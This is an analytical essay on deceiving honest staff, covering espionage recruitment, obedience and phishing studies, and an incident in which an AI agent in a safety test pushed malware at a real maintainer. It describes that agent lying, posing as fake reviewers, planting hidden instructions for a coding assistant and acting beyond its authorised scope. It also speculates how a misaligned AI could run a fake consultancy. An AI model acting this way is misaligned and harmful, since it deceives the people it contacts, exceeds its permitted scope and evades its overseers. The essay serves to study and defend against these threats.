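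Yeo's plan suggests that a hidden client may not be able to get everything it needs by deception. His handlers were content to use a false story to get background reports. To get classified files, Yeo planned to tell the officer the truth, presumably because no ordinary client asks a soldier for them. The officer would then have had to knowingly help or refuse, so his loyalty would have mattered a great deal. But the reports he had already written without knowing whom they were for would have made it harder to refuse.

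### The same method in 2025 and 2026

False consultancies have multiplied since Yeo's arrest, and large cuts to the federal workforce have given them more people to approach. About 212,000 federal workers had left their jobs by late January 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026). In March 2025, The Japan Times (2025) reported on a network of companies that advertised to laid-off officials. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said the network was part of a larger group of fake firms that also targeted AI researchers.

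The following month, the NCSC warned in its notice of job offers aimed at "unwitting individuals" and listed signs such as flattery, urgency, unusually high pay for remote work, and requests that start with innocuous reports and move on to sensitive ones. In November 2025 the Army sent a similar warning to more than a million personnel. In an earlier message, it had mentioned offers of $1,000 for a two-page paper.

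Nextgov/FCW counted at least five cases that the Justice Department announced in 2025 against current or former government personnel accused of passing sensitive information to foreign intelligence services, up from the usual one or two a year. Some of the conduct dated back to 2022, though, and the rise may partly reflect prosecutors being more eager to bring cases. In one case, a State Department employee shared classified documents with people he believed worked for overseas consulting firms. He must have known he was breaking the rules, but he was wrong about who the client was. Because of the deception, his handlers never had to ask him to betray his country to China, which he might have refused to do.

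Britain's security service, MI5, warned Parliament in November 2025 about two online recruiters. It believed they were genuine headhunters working for Chinese intelligence officers, according to The Nightly's *UK spy agency MI5 warns MPs over Chinese recruitment ‘headhunters’ using LinkedIn*. Targets would start by writing freelance "geopolitical reports" for companies that might be real or invented, Firstpost reported, and one of the recruiters had approached a former Conservative special adviser. China's embassy in London called the allegations fabricated, as PBS noted. MI5's director general said in 2023 that suspected Chinese operatives had approached up to 20,000 Britons online. FDD (2026) cites that figure in tracing current operations back to methods like Yeo's.

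On 3 June 2026 the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a joint bulletin on the practice. The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* describes how recruiters rank CVs by likely access to secrets, hold any interviews online and ask for a trial report, then say the client needs more privileged information. They pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report, often from the account of someone the writer has never met. Canadian officials add that recruiters may hide their true affiliation to preserve the target's "plausible deniability", which suggests that some writers may prefer not to ask about it.

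A week later the FBI seized 13 websites of fake consultancies. According to the Justice Department, the operators had used stolen identities, AI-generated photographs, contracts and confidentiality agreements, and had denied that any foreign government was involved. Lybrand's *FBI seizes over a dozen websites* reports that one site carried testimonials from characters in the comedy film *Anchorman*, that the FBI's affidavit lists seven recruits, and that it is unclear whether any of them shared classified material. FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026) describes another network of suspicious consulting sites, which researchers found within a month of the seizure.

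CNN later interviewed 12 people whom such firms had approached. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon employee, wrote a report from public sources for what claimed to be a Malaysian think tank and received $1,200, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua's summary of the investigation. Former colleagues then told him that the think tank did not exist and that its representative had contacted other Pentagon staff. Another target, a consultant, recorded a video call with his recruiter and gave the recording to the FBI. Boston University, where the recruiter claimed to work, had no record of her. In both cases, the deception was discovered by checking the client, not the target's own record. Holden Triplett, a former counterintelligence official, suggested that the government could run background checks on companies for former employees who receive job offers, which would extend vetting to the client,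 according to NDTV's *Chinese Spies Using Fake Jobs On LinkedIn To Get US Government Information*.

### If the client were an AI

In these warnings, human recruiters use AI as a tool to make photographs and websites, and none of the warnings describes an AI system as the client. But a misaligned AI with some money and an email account could use most of what made Yeo's scheme work. It could invent a consultancy, write the advertisement and answer applicants. Writers already accept clients they never meet, and their only contact may be a recruiter on a screen.

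Small tasks would help an AI for the same reason they help a state. Suppose the agent that deceived Ana had first paid one former employee of her company for a short report on how the industry manages its suppliers, and another for a report on how firewall requests are usually approved. Neither writer would have to reveal a secret, but the agent could use both reports to make its forged ticket more convincing.

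An AI client could also operate without the foreign links that Chinese intelligence has trouble avoiding. Yeo was a foreign national with clients abroad, so his recruits had a foreign contact to report. If an AI posed as a firm in Ohio, a writer who followed the rules on foreign contacts would have nothing to report. The rule about declaring outside work would still apply, since it covers both domestic and foreign jobs.

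The comparison fails on labour, because a state needs staff for each approach. Yeo checked the networking site almost daily, lived in the Washington area for about six months, and met one of his handlers roughly 20 times and another about 25. An AI system could write to all 400 applicants on the afternoon they applied and keep up the correspondence for a year. But Yeo also sat with the Army officer in person until he talked about the war. An AI system would have trouble doing that, because it would have to talk to him on a screen or hire someone to go in its place.

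The other difference is that the police can arrest a human handler and question him. Much of the detail in the court documents, including the number of CVs, comes from Yeo's own account. Arrest is less of a threat to recruiters who stay abroad, as the people behind the 13 websites did, but a state's officers can still be identified, and they can defect or make mistakes at an airport. If a misaligned AI runs on its developer's computers, the developer can shut it down and read its logs, which may be more reliable than a confession. If it runs on servers that someone was tricked into renting for it, investigators may reach only the people it deceived.

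The FBI believes that the people behind the 13 websites were working for China "wittingly or unwittingly", so even recruiters may not know whom they serve. In a state's operation, someone further up the chain does know, but an AI's operation might not include any such person. Everyone involved could then sincerely tell investigators the same false story, and investigators would have to rely on the payments, server records and messages.

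## Experiments in which honest staff obeyed a false request

The court papers on Yeo describe three people who wrote reports for him, but they don't show how many others turned him down. An experiment can count refusals because the researcher knows who received the false request and who complied. The researcher can also vary the request to find out how much compliance depends on the person and how much on what they were asked. This matters because vetting could help against deception only if it measured something that separates people who are deceived from those who aren't.

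### A telephone order for twice the maximum dose

Charles Hofling and colleagues published the classic experiment in 1966. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a researcher telephoned 22 hospital nurses on night duty and introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department. The nurses did not know him. He first had each of them look in the ward's medicine cupboard for Astroten, a drug whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, and then ordered 20 mg for a patient called Mr Jones. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

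A nurse had four good reasons to refuse. The caller was a stranger, hospital rules did not allow staff to give medicine on a telephone order, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the dose was double the limit printed on the box. Even so, 21 of the 22 began to comply, and only one asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward. (Astroten was a harmless placebo that the researchers had invented, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before anyone took it.)

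The researchers interviewed the nurses within about half an hour. Of the 21 who had complied, about half said they had not noticed the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. They also said doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused. So the nurses had already learned to ignore the rule that should have protected Mr Jones, because breaking it was a normal part of the job. Ana was in much the same position, having handled a dozen supplier requests that year.

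Asking the nurses in advance what they would do would probably not have revealed the danger. Hofling's team described the same situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse, including all 21 students. This comparison is limited because the two groups were different people, most of those who answered the questionnaire had not yet qualified, and nobody was on the telephone demanding an answer. But Simply Psychology also describes a 2025 study in which Mazzocco and colleagues asked 414 adults to predict the results of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, where an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. The adults expected much less obedience than Milgram found, and less from themselves than from other people. Telling half of them the true figure did not significantly change their predictions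 about themselves. A vetting officer who asked applicants how they would handle an irregular order would therefore mostly learn what they like to believe about themselves.

### The nurses who refused

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson ran a version of the experiment closer to ordinary hospital work. They telephoned 18 nurses and again ordered an overdose, but the caller gave the name of a doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could talk to colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 prepared to give it.

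Both samples are small, but the gap between 21 of 22 and 2 of 18 is far too large to be chance. The impersonation was, if anything, more convincing in the second experiment, since the nurses had reason to trust the name. The patients seem to have been protected because the nurses knew what too much Valium does, or could ask someone, or both. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, credits the chance to discuss the decision with others. That may be right, but Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so their result can't show which mattered.

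A later experiment suggests that having colleagues nearby is not enough to stop staff from following a wrong order. In 2020 Delaloye and colleagues ran a simulated emergency with 48 children's resuscitation teams, in which an actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong heart drug. Half of the teams followed the order, although every team had several professionals in the room. Teams were more likely to follow it when their members did not challenge one another and when the actor behaved more hierarchically. In a simulation by Violato and colleagues (2022), 21 of 59 students training as paramedics and respiratory therapists did not directly challenge a senior anaesthetist who persisted with a failing procedure. Hospitals also use formal double checks, which have similar problems.

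Milgram's own experiments also suggest that the situation affects obedience. He ran many versions, changing details such as where the experimenter stood and whether other people rebelled. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of these versions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum voltage. Eight features of the set-up affected that rate, including how directive, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was, how far away he was, and whether a group pressed the participant to disobey. The analysis compares versions of the experiment, so it doesn't rule out differences between individuals, but it does show that an organisation can change how many people obey by changing the situation they are in.

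Understanding firewalls well and having colleagues to consult would not be enough to keep Ana safe. Rank and Jacobson's nurses could see the harm in the order itself, because an overdose of Valium is dangerous whoever orders it. But a connection to a backup supplier is harmful only if the supplier is fake, and neither Ana's expertise nor a colleague looking at the same ticket would reveal that.

### An email from a colonel who did not exist

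Hofling's nurses had a doctor waiting on the phone. An email puts less pressure on the reader, who has time to check it. In spring 2004 Aaron Ferguson, a visiting professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested whether cadets would use that time. He describes the exercise in EDUCAUSE's *Fostering E-Mail Security Awareness*.

Ferguson's team randomly chose four cadets from each year group in every company, 512 of about 4,200 in all. Each received an email from a Colonel Robert Melville. "There was a problem with your last grade report," he wrote, according to IT World Canada's *Human error ranked top security worry*, and he told them to click a link and check their details. Melville was not in the academy's address book, and his office was supposedly on the seventh floor of Washington Hall, which the cadets visited often and which has no seventh floor.

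About 80% of the cadets clicked. Among first-year cadets, who had all received four hours of teaching on computer security, 90% did. One cadet explained that the email "looked suspicious but it was from an Army colonel", so he assumed it was legitimate. Ferguson had designed the message to rely on the colonel's rank, because cadets at West Point learn to act on any email from a colonel.

Ferguson acknowledges that the test had weaknesses. It took place three weeks before the end of the semester, when cadets were anxious about grades. By coincidence, a senior officer had sent final-year cadets a genuine email about their grade reports three days earlier. Ferguson doubts that this email made much difference, because second- and third-year cadets, who hadn't received it, clicked about as often. The test also had no comparison message from, say, a fictitious civilian, so it can't show how much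 the rank added. And clicking on a link is a much smaller step than giving a patient a drug.

Still, West Point selects and trains people for the qualities that loyalty vetting looks for, and one of those qualities, readiness to carry out orders, helped the sender here. The academy could hardly train that readiness out of future officers, but it could teach them to look up the sender first, which in the colonel's case would have taken less than a minute.

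### Eight months of false emails at a hospital

Most large employers now send their own staff false emails like Ferguson's to teach them to recognise phishing, in which an attacker uses a deceptive message to get someone to click on a harmful link or give away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomised experiment that tested whether this training works.

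The subjects were 19,789 full-time employees of UC San Diego Health, including doctors, nurses and office staff. About once a month for eight months in 2023, the hospital's security team sent each of them one of ten false emails. The team had randomly assigned them to five groups. In four of the groups, people who clicked on the link saw training, either a page of advice or a set of interactive questions. People in the fifth group saw only an error page, so their later clicks showed how staff behaved without training.

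On average, trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. The difference is statistically significant, but the email people received affected click rates far more than training did. The table shows the click rates for five of the emails.

| False email | Untrained group | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
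| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8% to 10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

Training helped most against the login message, which few people believed even without training. It did almost nothing against the message about vacation policy, so it would barely hinder an attacker who needs only one person to click. If the attacker sends that message to ten people who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 97.6% if they are untrained and 97.1% if they belong to the best of the trained groups.

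One reason is that few people paid attention to the training. Staff closed the page at once in more than a third of the sessions and formally completed only 24%. Those who had finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later tests than others who had been offered one, although people who finish training may be more careful to begin with. The hospital's compulsory annual course made no measurable difference either. Staff who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

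The results come from a single organisation, and a click is not the same as handing over a password. Ho and colleagues also did not study whether training makes people report suspicious messages sooner, which could matter more than a slightly lower click rate. But their main finding fits earlier work they cite, including a 15-month study by Lain and colleagues of 14,000 employees at another organisation. In that study, similar training had no benefit and may have made people slightly more likely to be fooled.

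### Can anyone tell in advance who will be deceived?

Past conduct is the best-supported predictor of who will obey a false request. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Gordon and colleagues of hospital staff who had failed at least five phishing tests in two years. After their employer made them take an intensive course, they still failed more often than their colleagues.

The San Diego figures also suggest, on a larger scale, that some people are easier to deceive than others. If all staff had been equally likely to click, about 1% would have clicked on four or more of the emails, but 3.5% did. An employer that kept records of who clicked would have a measure with a likelihood ratio above 1, which the polygraph cannot provide for people who have not yet been deceived.

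But most of the people who were deceived had no such record. That 3.5% produced only about 15% of the clicks, so if the hospital had identified them in advance and never hired them, about 85% of the clicks would have remained. In the first month 9.7% of staff clicked, and by the end 56% had done so at least once. Hundreds of people ignored seven false emails and then clicked on the eighth. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that someone will ignore the next false message, particularly if the sender has learned from the earlier ones.

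There is less evidence on rank. First-year cadets at West Point were the most likely to click, but they made up a quarter of the sample and only about 28% of those who clicked, so watching only the newest recruits would have missed most of the people who clicked. Ho and colleagues used anonymised records and could not compare surgeons with clerks. Seniority could either raise or lower the risk of being fooled, since senior people have more experience but fewer colleagues who feel able to question them.

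The nurse experiments can't show which personality traits lead people to refuse, because only one of Hofling's nurses did. For *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders* (1995), Krackow and Blass sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses about the last time they had carried out or refused an order they thought might harm a patient. According to JoVE, those who refused had a stronger sense of personal responsibility. Of the traits in these studies, this is the most promising for a vetting officer, because an interviewer could ask about it. But the nurses were recalling events whose outcome they knew. Those who refused may well remember feeling responsible, and those who obeyed have a reason to remember the decision as the doctor's.

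The finding also concerns orders that the nurses recognised as potentially harmful. Feeling responsible gives a person the courage to refuse such an order, but it can't help someone who sees no harm in what they are doing. Ana might open the connection because she feels entirely responsible for the firewall and would be at fault for a missing backup supplier.

Responsibility may also depend on the job as much as on the person. Dr Smith promised to sign the form himself, which could have made the dose seem like his responsibility. An employer who wants staff to feel responsible could start by not letting anyone act on someone else's promise to sign.

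### When the requester is an AI

In all of these tests, people wrote the messages or made the calls. The best evidence on how much an AI could add comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that first appeared in June and has since been extended. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which.

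In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more.

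The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters improved a little, but not enough to rule out chance, and the AI still won by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Normally it answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. It made about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation, against about 12 when limited to the debaters' length and speed, and more people changed their minds in conversations with more claims.

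Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was wrong (a correlation of 0.05). This suggests that if Ana wrote back to ask about the new supplier, she could immediately receive a page of plausible detail and have little idea which parts to doubt.

An AI pretending to be Ana's manager would have to give up some of this advantage, because a manager who sent 300 words in under a second would seem suspicious. The AI that wrote at human speed seemed more human to the people who talked to it. It also did as well as the coached debaters, so an impersonator writing at that speed might still be as persuasive as an expert. An assistant that Ana knew to be an AI would not need to slow down.

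Changing someone's opinion about policy is very different from getting them to act. In the fourth experiment, the AI and 18 professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a conversation on another subject, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. This experiment measured what people did, but they could lose only £1, and giving to a children's charity broke no rule.

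These experiments also don't measure impersonation, so they can't show how often staff would obey a false work request written by an AI. A direct test would randomly assign staff to receive one of two versions of the same request, one written by an AI and the other by a skilled person, and count how many complied with each. The San Diego results suggest that an AI that wrote no better than a person could still do well by trying many versions and keeping the best. The hospital took its emails from a vendor's stock templates, and the most successful email drew about 17 times as many clicks as the least successful.

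Much the same goes for telephone calls. Spoken persuasion may work differently from text, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, and people might do better against an AI when they can use their voices. But Dr Smith only needed to sound like a doctor in a hurry, and didn't have to be eloquent or sound like anyone the nurses knew.

### A stranger's message and a colleague's

Most of these experiments measure a person's response to one message or one conversation with a stranger. Hofling's calls lasted ten minutes at most. The San Diego study ran for eight months, but its false emails did not come from a source that had been useful to the staff during that time. A misaligned AI inside a company could answer Ana's questions correctly every day for months before it needed her to open a connection.

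A follow-up to the persuasion experiments suggests that the AI's effect may fade with time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading would not protect Ana, because the agent needs to deceive her only once. It would help more in Ben's case, but he talks to the agent every day, so it could keep renewing the effect. The researchers leave open whether repeated conversations add up in this way.

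Months of honest work would probably make staff trust the assistant more, and would let it learn which requests they approve without checking. But staff would also learn the assistant's habits, and might notice when it made an unusual request. Similarly, Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew the drug, which may be part of why they refused the order. These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

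An employer could find out by having its own assistant make a harmless false request after several months of normal use, but it would need to do this carefully. At West Point, Ferguson first planned to send a scolding message to every cadet who clicked, and the academy's chief information officer objected that this would destroy the trust between the cadets and his office. Staff who learned that their assistant had been told to trick them might stop believing it when it was right, or stop reporting their mistakes to the people who ran the test.

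## The AI agent that pressed a software maintainer to accept harmful code

In the tests on nurses, cadets and hospital staff, a researcher chose the false request that people received. In July 2026 an AI agent wrote its own false requests and sent them to strangers, which nobody had intended. The agent ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing how well it could hack. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had never before seen unprompted deception emerge so clearly in the real world. Agents in the earlier cases AISI knew of had attacked computer systems or tricked automated graders, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

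The strangers worked on open-source software, programs whose code anyone can read and copy. Much of this work happens on the website GitHub. Someone who wants to change a program there edits a copy and submits a *pull request*, a proposal to add the edits to the original. A *maintainer*, who looks after the project and is often an unpaid volunteer, then merges the change or closes the request. If the maintainer merges harmful code, everyone who installs the next version may get it, in what is called a supply-chain attack.

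A pull request, like the ticket in Ana's queue, is a request for someone with the necessary access to let something in. A maintainer who merged the agent's code, believing that a fellow developer had fixed a bug, would have been an unwitting helper.

### What AISI was testing

AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, to measure hacking ability. An agent gets a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it alone over many steps. In this exercise, AISI compared a new range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. Mythos 5 was used in 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35.

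The institute gave the agents access to the open internet, partly so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters for blocking misuse, to measure everything the models could do. Ordinary customers don't get either model in this configuration.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorized. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Many of the 19 actions were not attempts to deceive anyone, and most came from one agent's sustained effort, so these counts don't measure how often an AI system would try to deceive people.

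### One request after another

That agent needed a way into a computer on the simulated network. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that, while searching the internet, the agent found a real developer whose email address used a domain that also appeared in the test network's records. The match was a coincidence, but the agent concluded that it could reach its target through the developer's projects, one of which was a network scanner called myNetwork.

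Using an account named miraholt31, the agent submitted a pull request that contained hidden malware and described it as a fix for a crash. It said it had reviewed the code itself and believed the change was ready to merge. It also emailed two developers under invented names to press for approval, writing in Danish to one who spoke it, as The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports.

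The first person known to have objected, Sinan Can Demir, had no role in the project. He was a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas who had been turned down for more than 20 internships that summer and was looking for projects to contribute to so he could improve his CV. He posted a warning that the pull request contained malware, he told Reuters in an interview that Carrier Management (2026) reprinted. He also found that the agent had hidden instructions for the developer's AI coding assistant in another of the developer's projects.

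The agent replied that nothing in its change downloaded or ran anything. It then joined the discussion from a second account, posing as Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany, who said she had reviewed the code herself and found no malware. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting as Brandt "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked the second for the independent verification.

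The agent also rewrote the history of its changes to remove the evidence, and claimed that the malicious part had been left in by accident after private testing. While saying publicly that it had fixed this mistake, it put in a new version of the malware, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It had first said that the request contained nothing harmful, and then that the harmful part was an accident. A maintainer who noticed this contradiction could have refused the request without understanding the code.

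Demir thought he was arguing with a human "because it was clearly lying to me", but the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. So he ran the code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of his computer, and asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to help him assess it. Both checks supported his original conclusion that the code was harmful. The maintainer eventually agreed with him and closed the request "for security reasons".

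The whole sequence took about 34.5 hours. According to DHInsights, the agent stopped trying to persuade people only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, and the maintainer later closed the pull request. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on the morning of 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and shut down all the runs within an hour.

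### What stopped it

Nobody had vetted Demir or the maintainer, and vetting either of them probably would not have helped. A clearance would have shown that the maintainer was honest, and the agent was relying on that honesty. The agent's attempt failed because someone looked at the code and then ran it somewhere safe.

AISI credits a maintainer with catching the malicious request and a member of the public with testing the code in isolation. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on preventing AI misalignment, also credits both. Reuters gives the student a larger role because his warning came before the maintainer's refusal. Reuters checked his story against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time, but could not reach the maintainer, so it is unclear whether the maintainer would have merged the change if Demir had found an internship.

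Testing the code was also risky. According to the technical report, the agent briefly had access to the sandbox of a wary outsider, presumably Demir, while he was testing the code. If he had run it on his ordinary laptop, the agent could have gained access to his files. Staff who are told to examine suspicious requests therefore need somewhere safe to do it.

The attack also took place in public, where anyone could read the change and object. Ana's ticket would be visible only to her and perhaps a few colleagues, none of whom would look through the firewall queue unasked. Her company would have to assign someone to do what Demir did by chance.

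AISI wrote that in several of the cases it catalogued, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that security specialists similarly warned against relying on one person's judgement for approval. A second approver would help only if that person were independent of both the first approver and whoever made the request.

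### Did the agent think these people were real?

AISI acknowledges that its own choices helped produce this behaviour. In some runs, staff had given agents on the harder range the instructions written for the easier one, so the agents concluded that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI has not been able to confirm that this mistake made the behaviour worse, and in some runs agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. Out-Law, a legal news service, points out that staff had also not told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. Willison found attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no misuse filters.

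The agent was also pursuing the ultimate goal AISI had given it, not a secret one of its own. It was misaligned because it adopted the intermediate goal of getting a stranger to accept malware, which neither AISI nor Anthropic had intended. Knowing that the agent was only trying to pass a test would not have helped the maintainer.

It is less clear whether the agent understood that it was deceiving real people. At one point its reasoning included the conclusion that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it seems to have decided that the developers were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, its lies were closer to bluffing in a game. In August, AISI called the evidence mixed. (Some of it is also indirect, because a smaller model wrote the summaries of the agent's reasoning. The Record reports that this smaller model appeared at one point to refuse to continue, on the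 grounds that it would not help with social engineering.)

In November, AISI researchers published experiments on this question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They restarted the task from just before the agent submitted its malicious change, in a simulation with no internet connection. An agent on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far, and the researchers added up to 16 notes to this summary stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the agent continue or asked it directly about what it was doing.

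With about four notes, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it carry on with the task, it continued the attack or prepared one in all 25 trials, even with all 16 notes giving evidence that the victim was real. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 trials.

The researchers also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, and it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was fake. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model took this as a sign that the maintainer was a planted target, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the agent continue. They call this "motivated reasoning"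 and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish a task. They describe their evidence for that cause as indirect because they lack details of the training.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested a compatible explanation, according to The Decoder. A model may learn separate habits for separate kinds of task, so that in a hacking challenge it pursues the goal single-mindedly and does not apply the caution it learned elsewhere. This would explain why the model could correctly answer a question about harm and still attack. If he is right, an employee who asked an agent whether its request was safe would learn little about what the agent would do.

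Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its reasoning for not doing so in the other cases.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
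| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that holds back over practical obstacles might attack once attacking becomes easier. However, Anthropic's newer models suspected more often that they were being tested for alignment, which may be why they behaved better. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret too. None of these figures is an estimate of how often the models would attack someone in ordinary use.

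The detailed analysis so far comes from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which built the model, so both have a stake in the matter. AISI has arranged a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The review's scope was still unsettled in August, and by November AISI was sharing the transcripts. Anthropic has a separate agreement with METR, but it covers incidents in the company's own testing.

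### Invented supporters

A maintainer who is unsure about a change would sensibly consider other people's opinions of it. Lena Brandt was created to exploit that habit. On the project's page, two developers appeared to disagree with one student, and even the student, who had found the malware, began to doubt himself.

Some invented figures show how misleading this can be. Suppose an honest, competent reviewer approves 95% of clean changes and 20% of malicious ones. A clean change is then 4.75 times as likely to be approved as a malicious one. If Demir's warning has left the maintainer thinking the code is equally likely to be clean or malicious, one such approval raises the probability that it is clean to about 83%. A second, from an independent reviewer, raises it to about 96%.

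But if the person proposing the change controls both accounts, both approvals will appear whether the code is clean or malicious. Each approval then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability should stay at 50%. A maintainer who assumed the accounts were independent would be 96% confident that the code is clean, and ten more accounts would make the error worse. Running the code gives evidence that does not depend on how many people seem to approve of it. The maintainer could also try to contact a supporter through an address found elsewhere, which would help show whether she exists.

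The agent also tried false corroboration on other AI agents. In a message that looked like an automated notice, it told the next AI agent that the change had already been approved and only needed to be merged. A company that used one AI system to check another's requests would have to make sure the checker didn't treat such a notice as proof of approval.

### The xz Utils case

Pressure from apparently independent accounts has worked before. xz Utils is a set of free compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In late 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to Lasse Collin, who had maintained the tools for years. The following spring, other accounts, with names such as Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term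 mental health problems and reminded them that the project was an unpaid hobby.

He gradually gave Tan more responsibility, and by 2023 Tan was publishing new versions himself. In early 2024 Tan released two versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get into the computers that ran them. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it that March after noticing that logins to a test machine took about half a second too long. By then, few systems other than those running test releases of Linux had installed the affected versions.

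Nobody has publicly established who Tan was or who ran the complaining accounts. The accounts had almost no history elsewhere, and many researchers suspect they belonged to the same operation. No AI is known to have taken part.

The complaining accounts pushed Collin to share control of the project, rather than vouching for code as Lena Brandt did. Tan was the obvious person to share it with. This approach took much longer than the 34.5 hours Mythos 5 spent on myNetwork, but it gained the attacker far more, because once Tan was a maintainer he could publish malicious code without persuading anyone to approve it.

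Vetting Collin would have shown that he was conscientious and overworked. Vetting Tan might have helped, because whoever was behind that name knew what they were doing, and demanding proof of identity could have exposed or deterred them. But a well-resourced attacker might have supplied good forgeries, and a hobby project has no one to check them. Freund caught the backdoor the same way Demir caught the malware, by investigating what the software did.

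The agent in AISI's test used an account with no reputation, and its first request was harmful. A more patient agent could earn some trust first, as Tan did, and AI could make that stage much quicker. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an AI-run account called Kai Gritun that sent fixes to popular projects and quickly built a reputation that would have taken a human developer months. The fixes were technically correct, so they are not evidence of an attack. But a maintainer who had accepted several would have had good reason to check the next one less closely.

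## Two-person rules in nuclear weapons handling and hospitals

The usual way to avoid depending on one person's alertness is to involve a second person. A two-person rule requires two authorised people for an action, each able to judge whether it is correct. Under such a rule, Ana could not open the connection until a colleague who also understood firewalls had approved it.

Nuclear weapons crews have long worked under a two-person rule. Russia's nuclear weapons guards work in threes, according to *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004). Many hospitals similarly require a second nurse to check certain drugs before the patient gets them.

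### Why a traitor needs a partner

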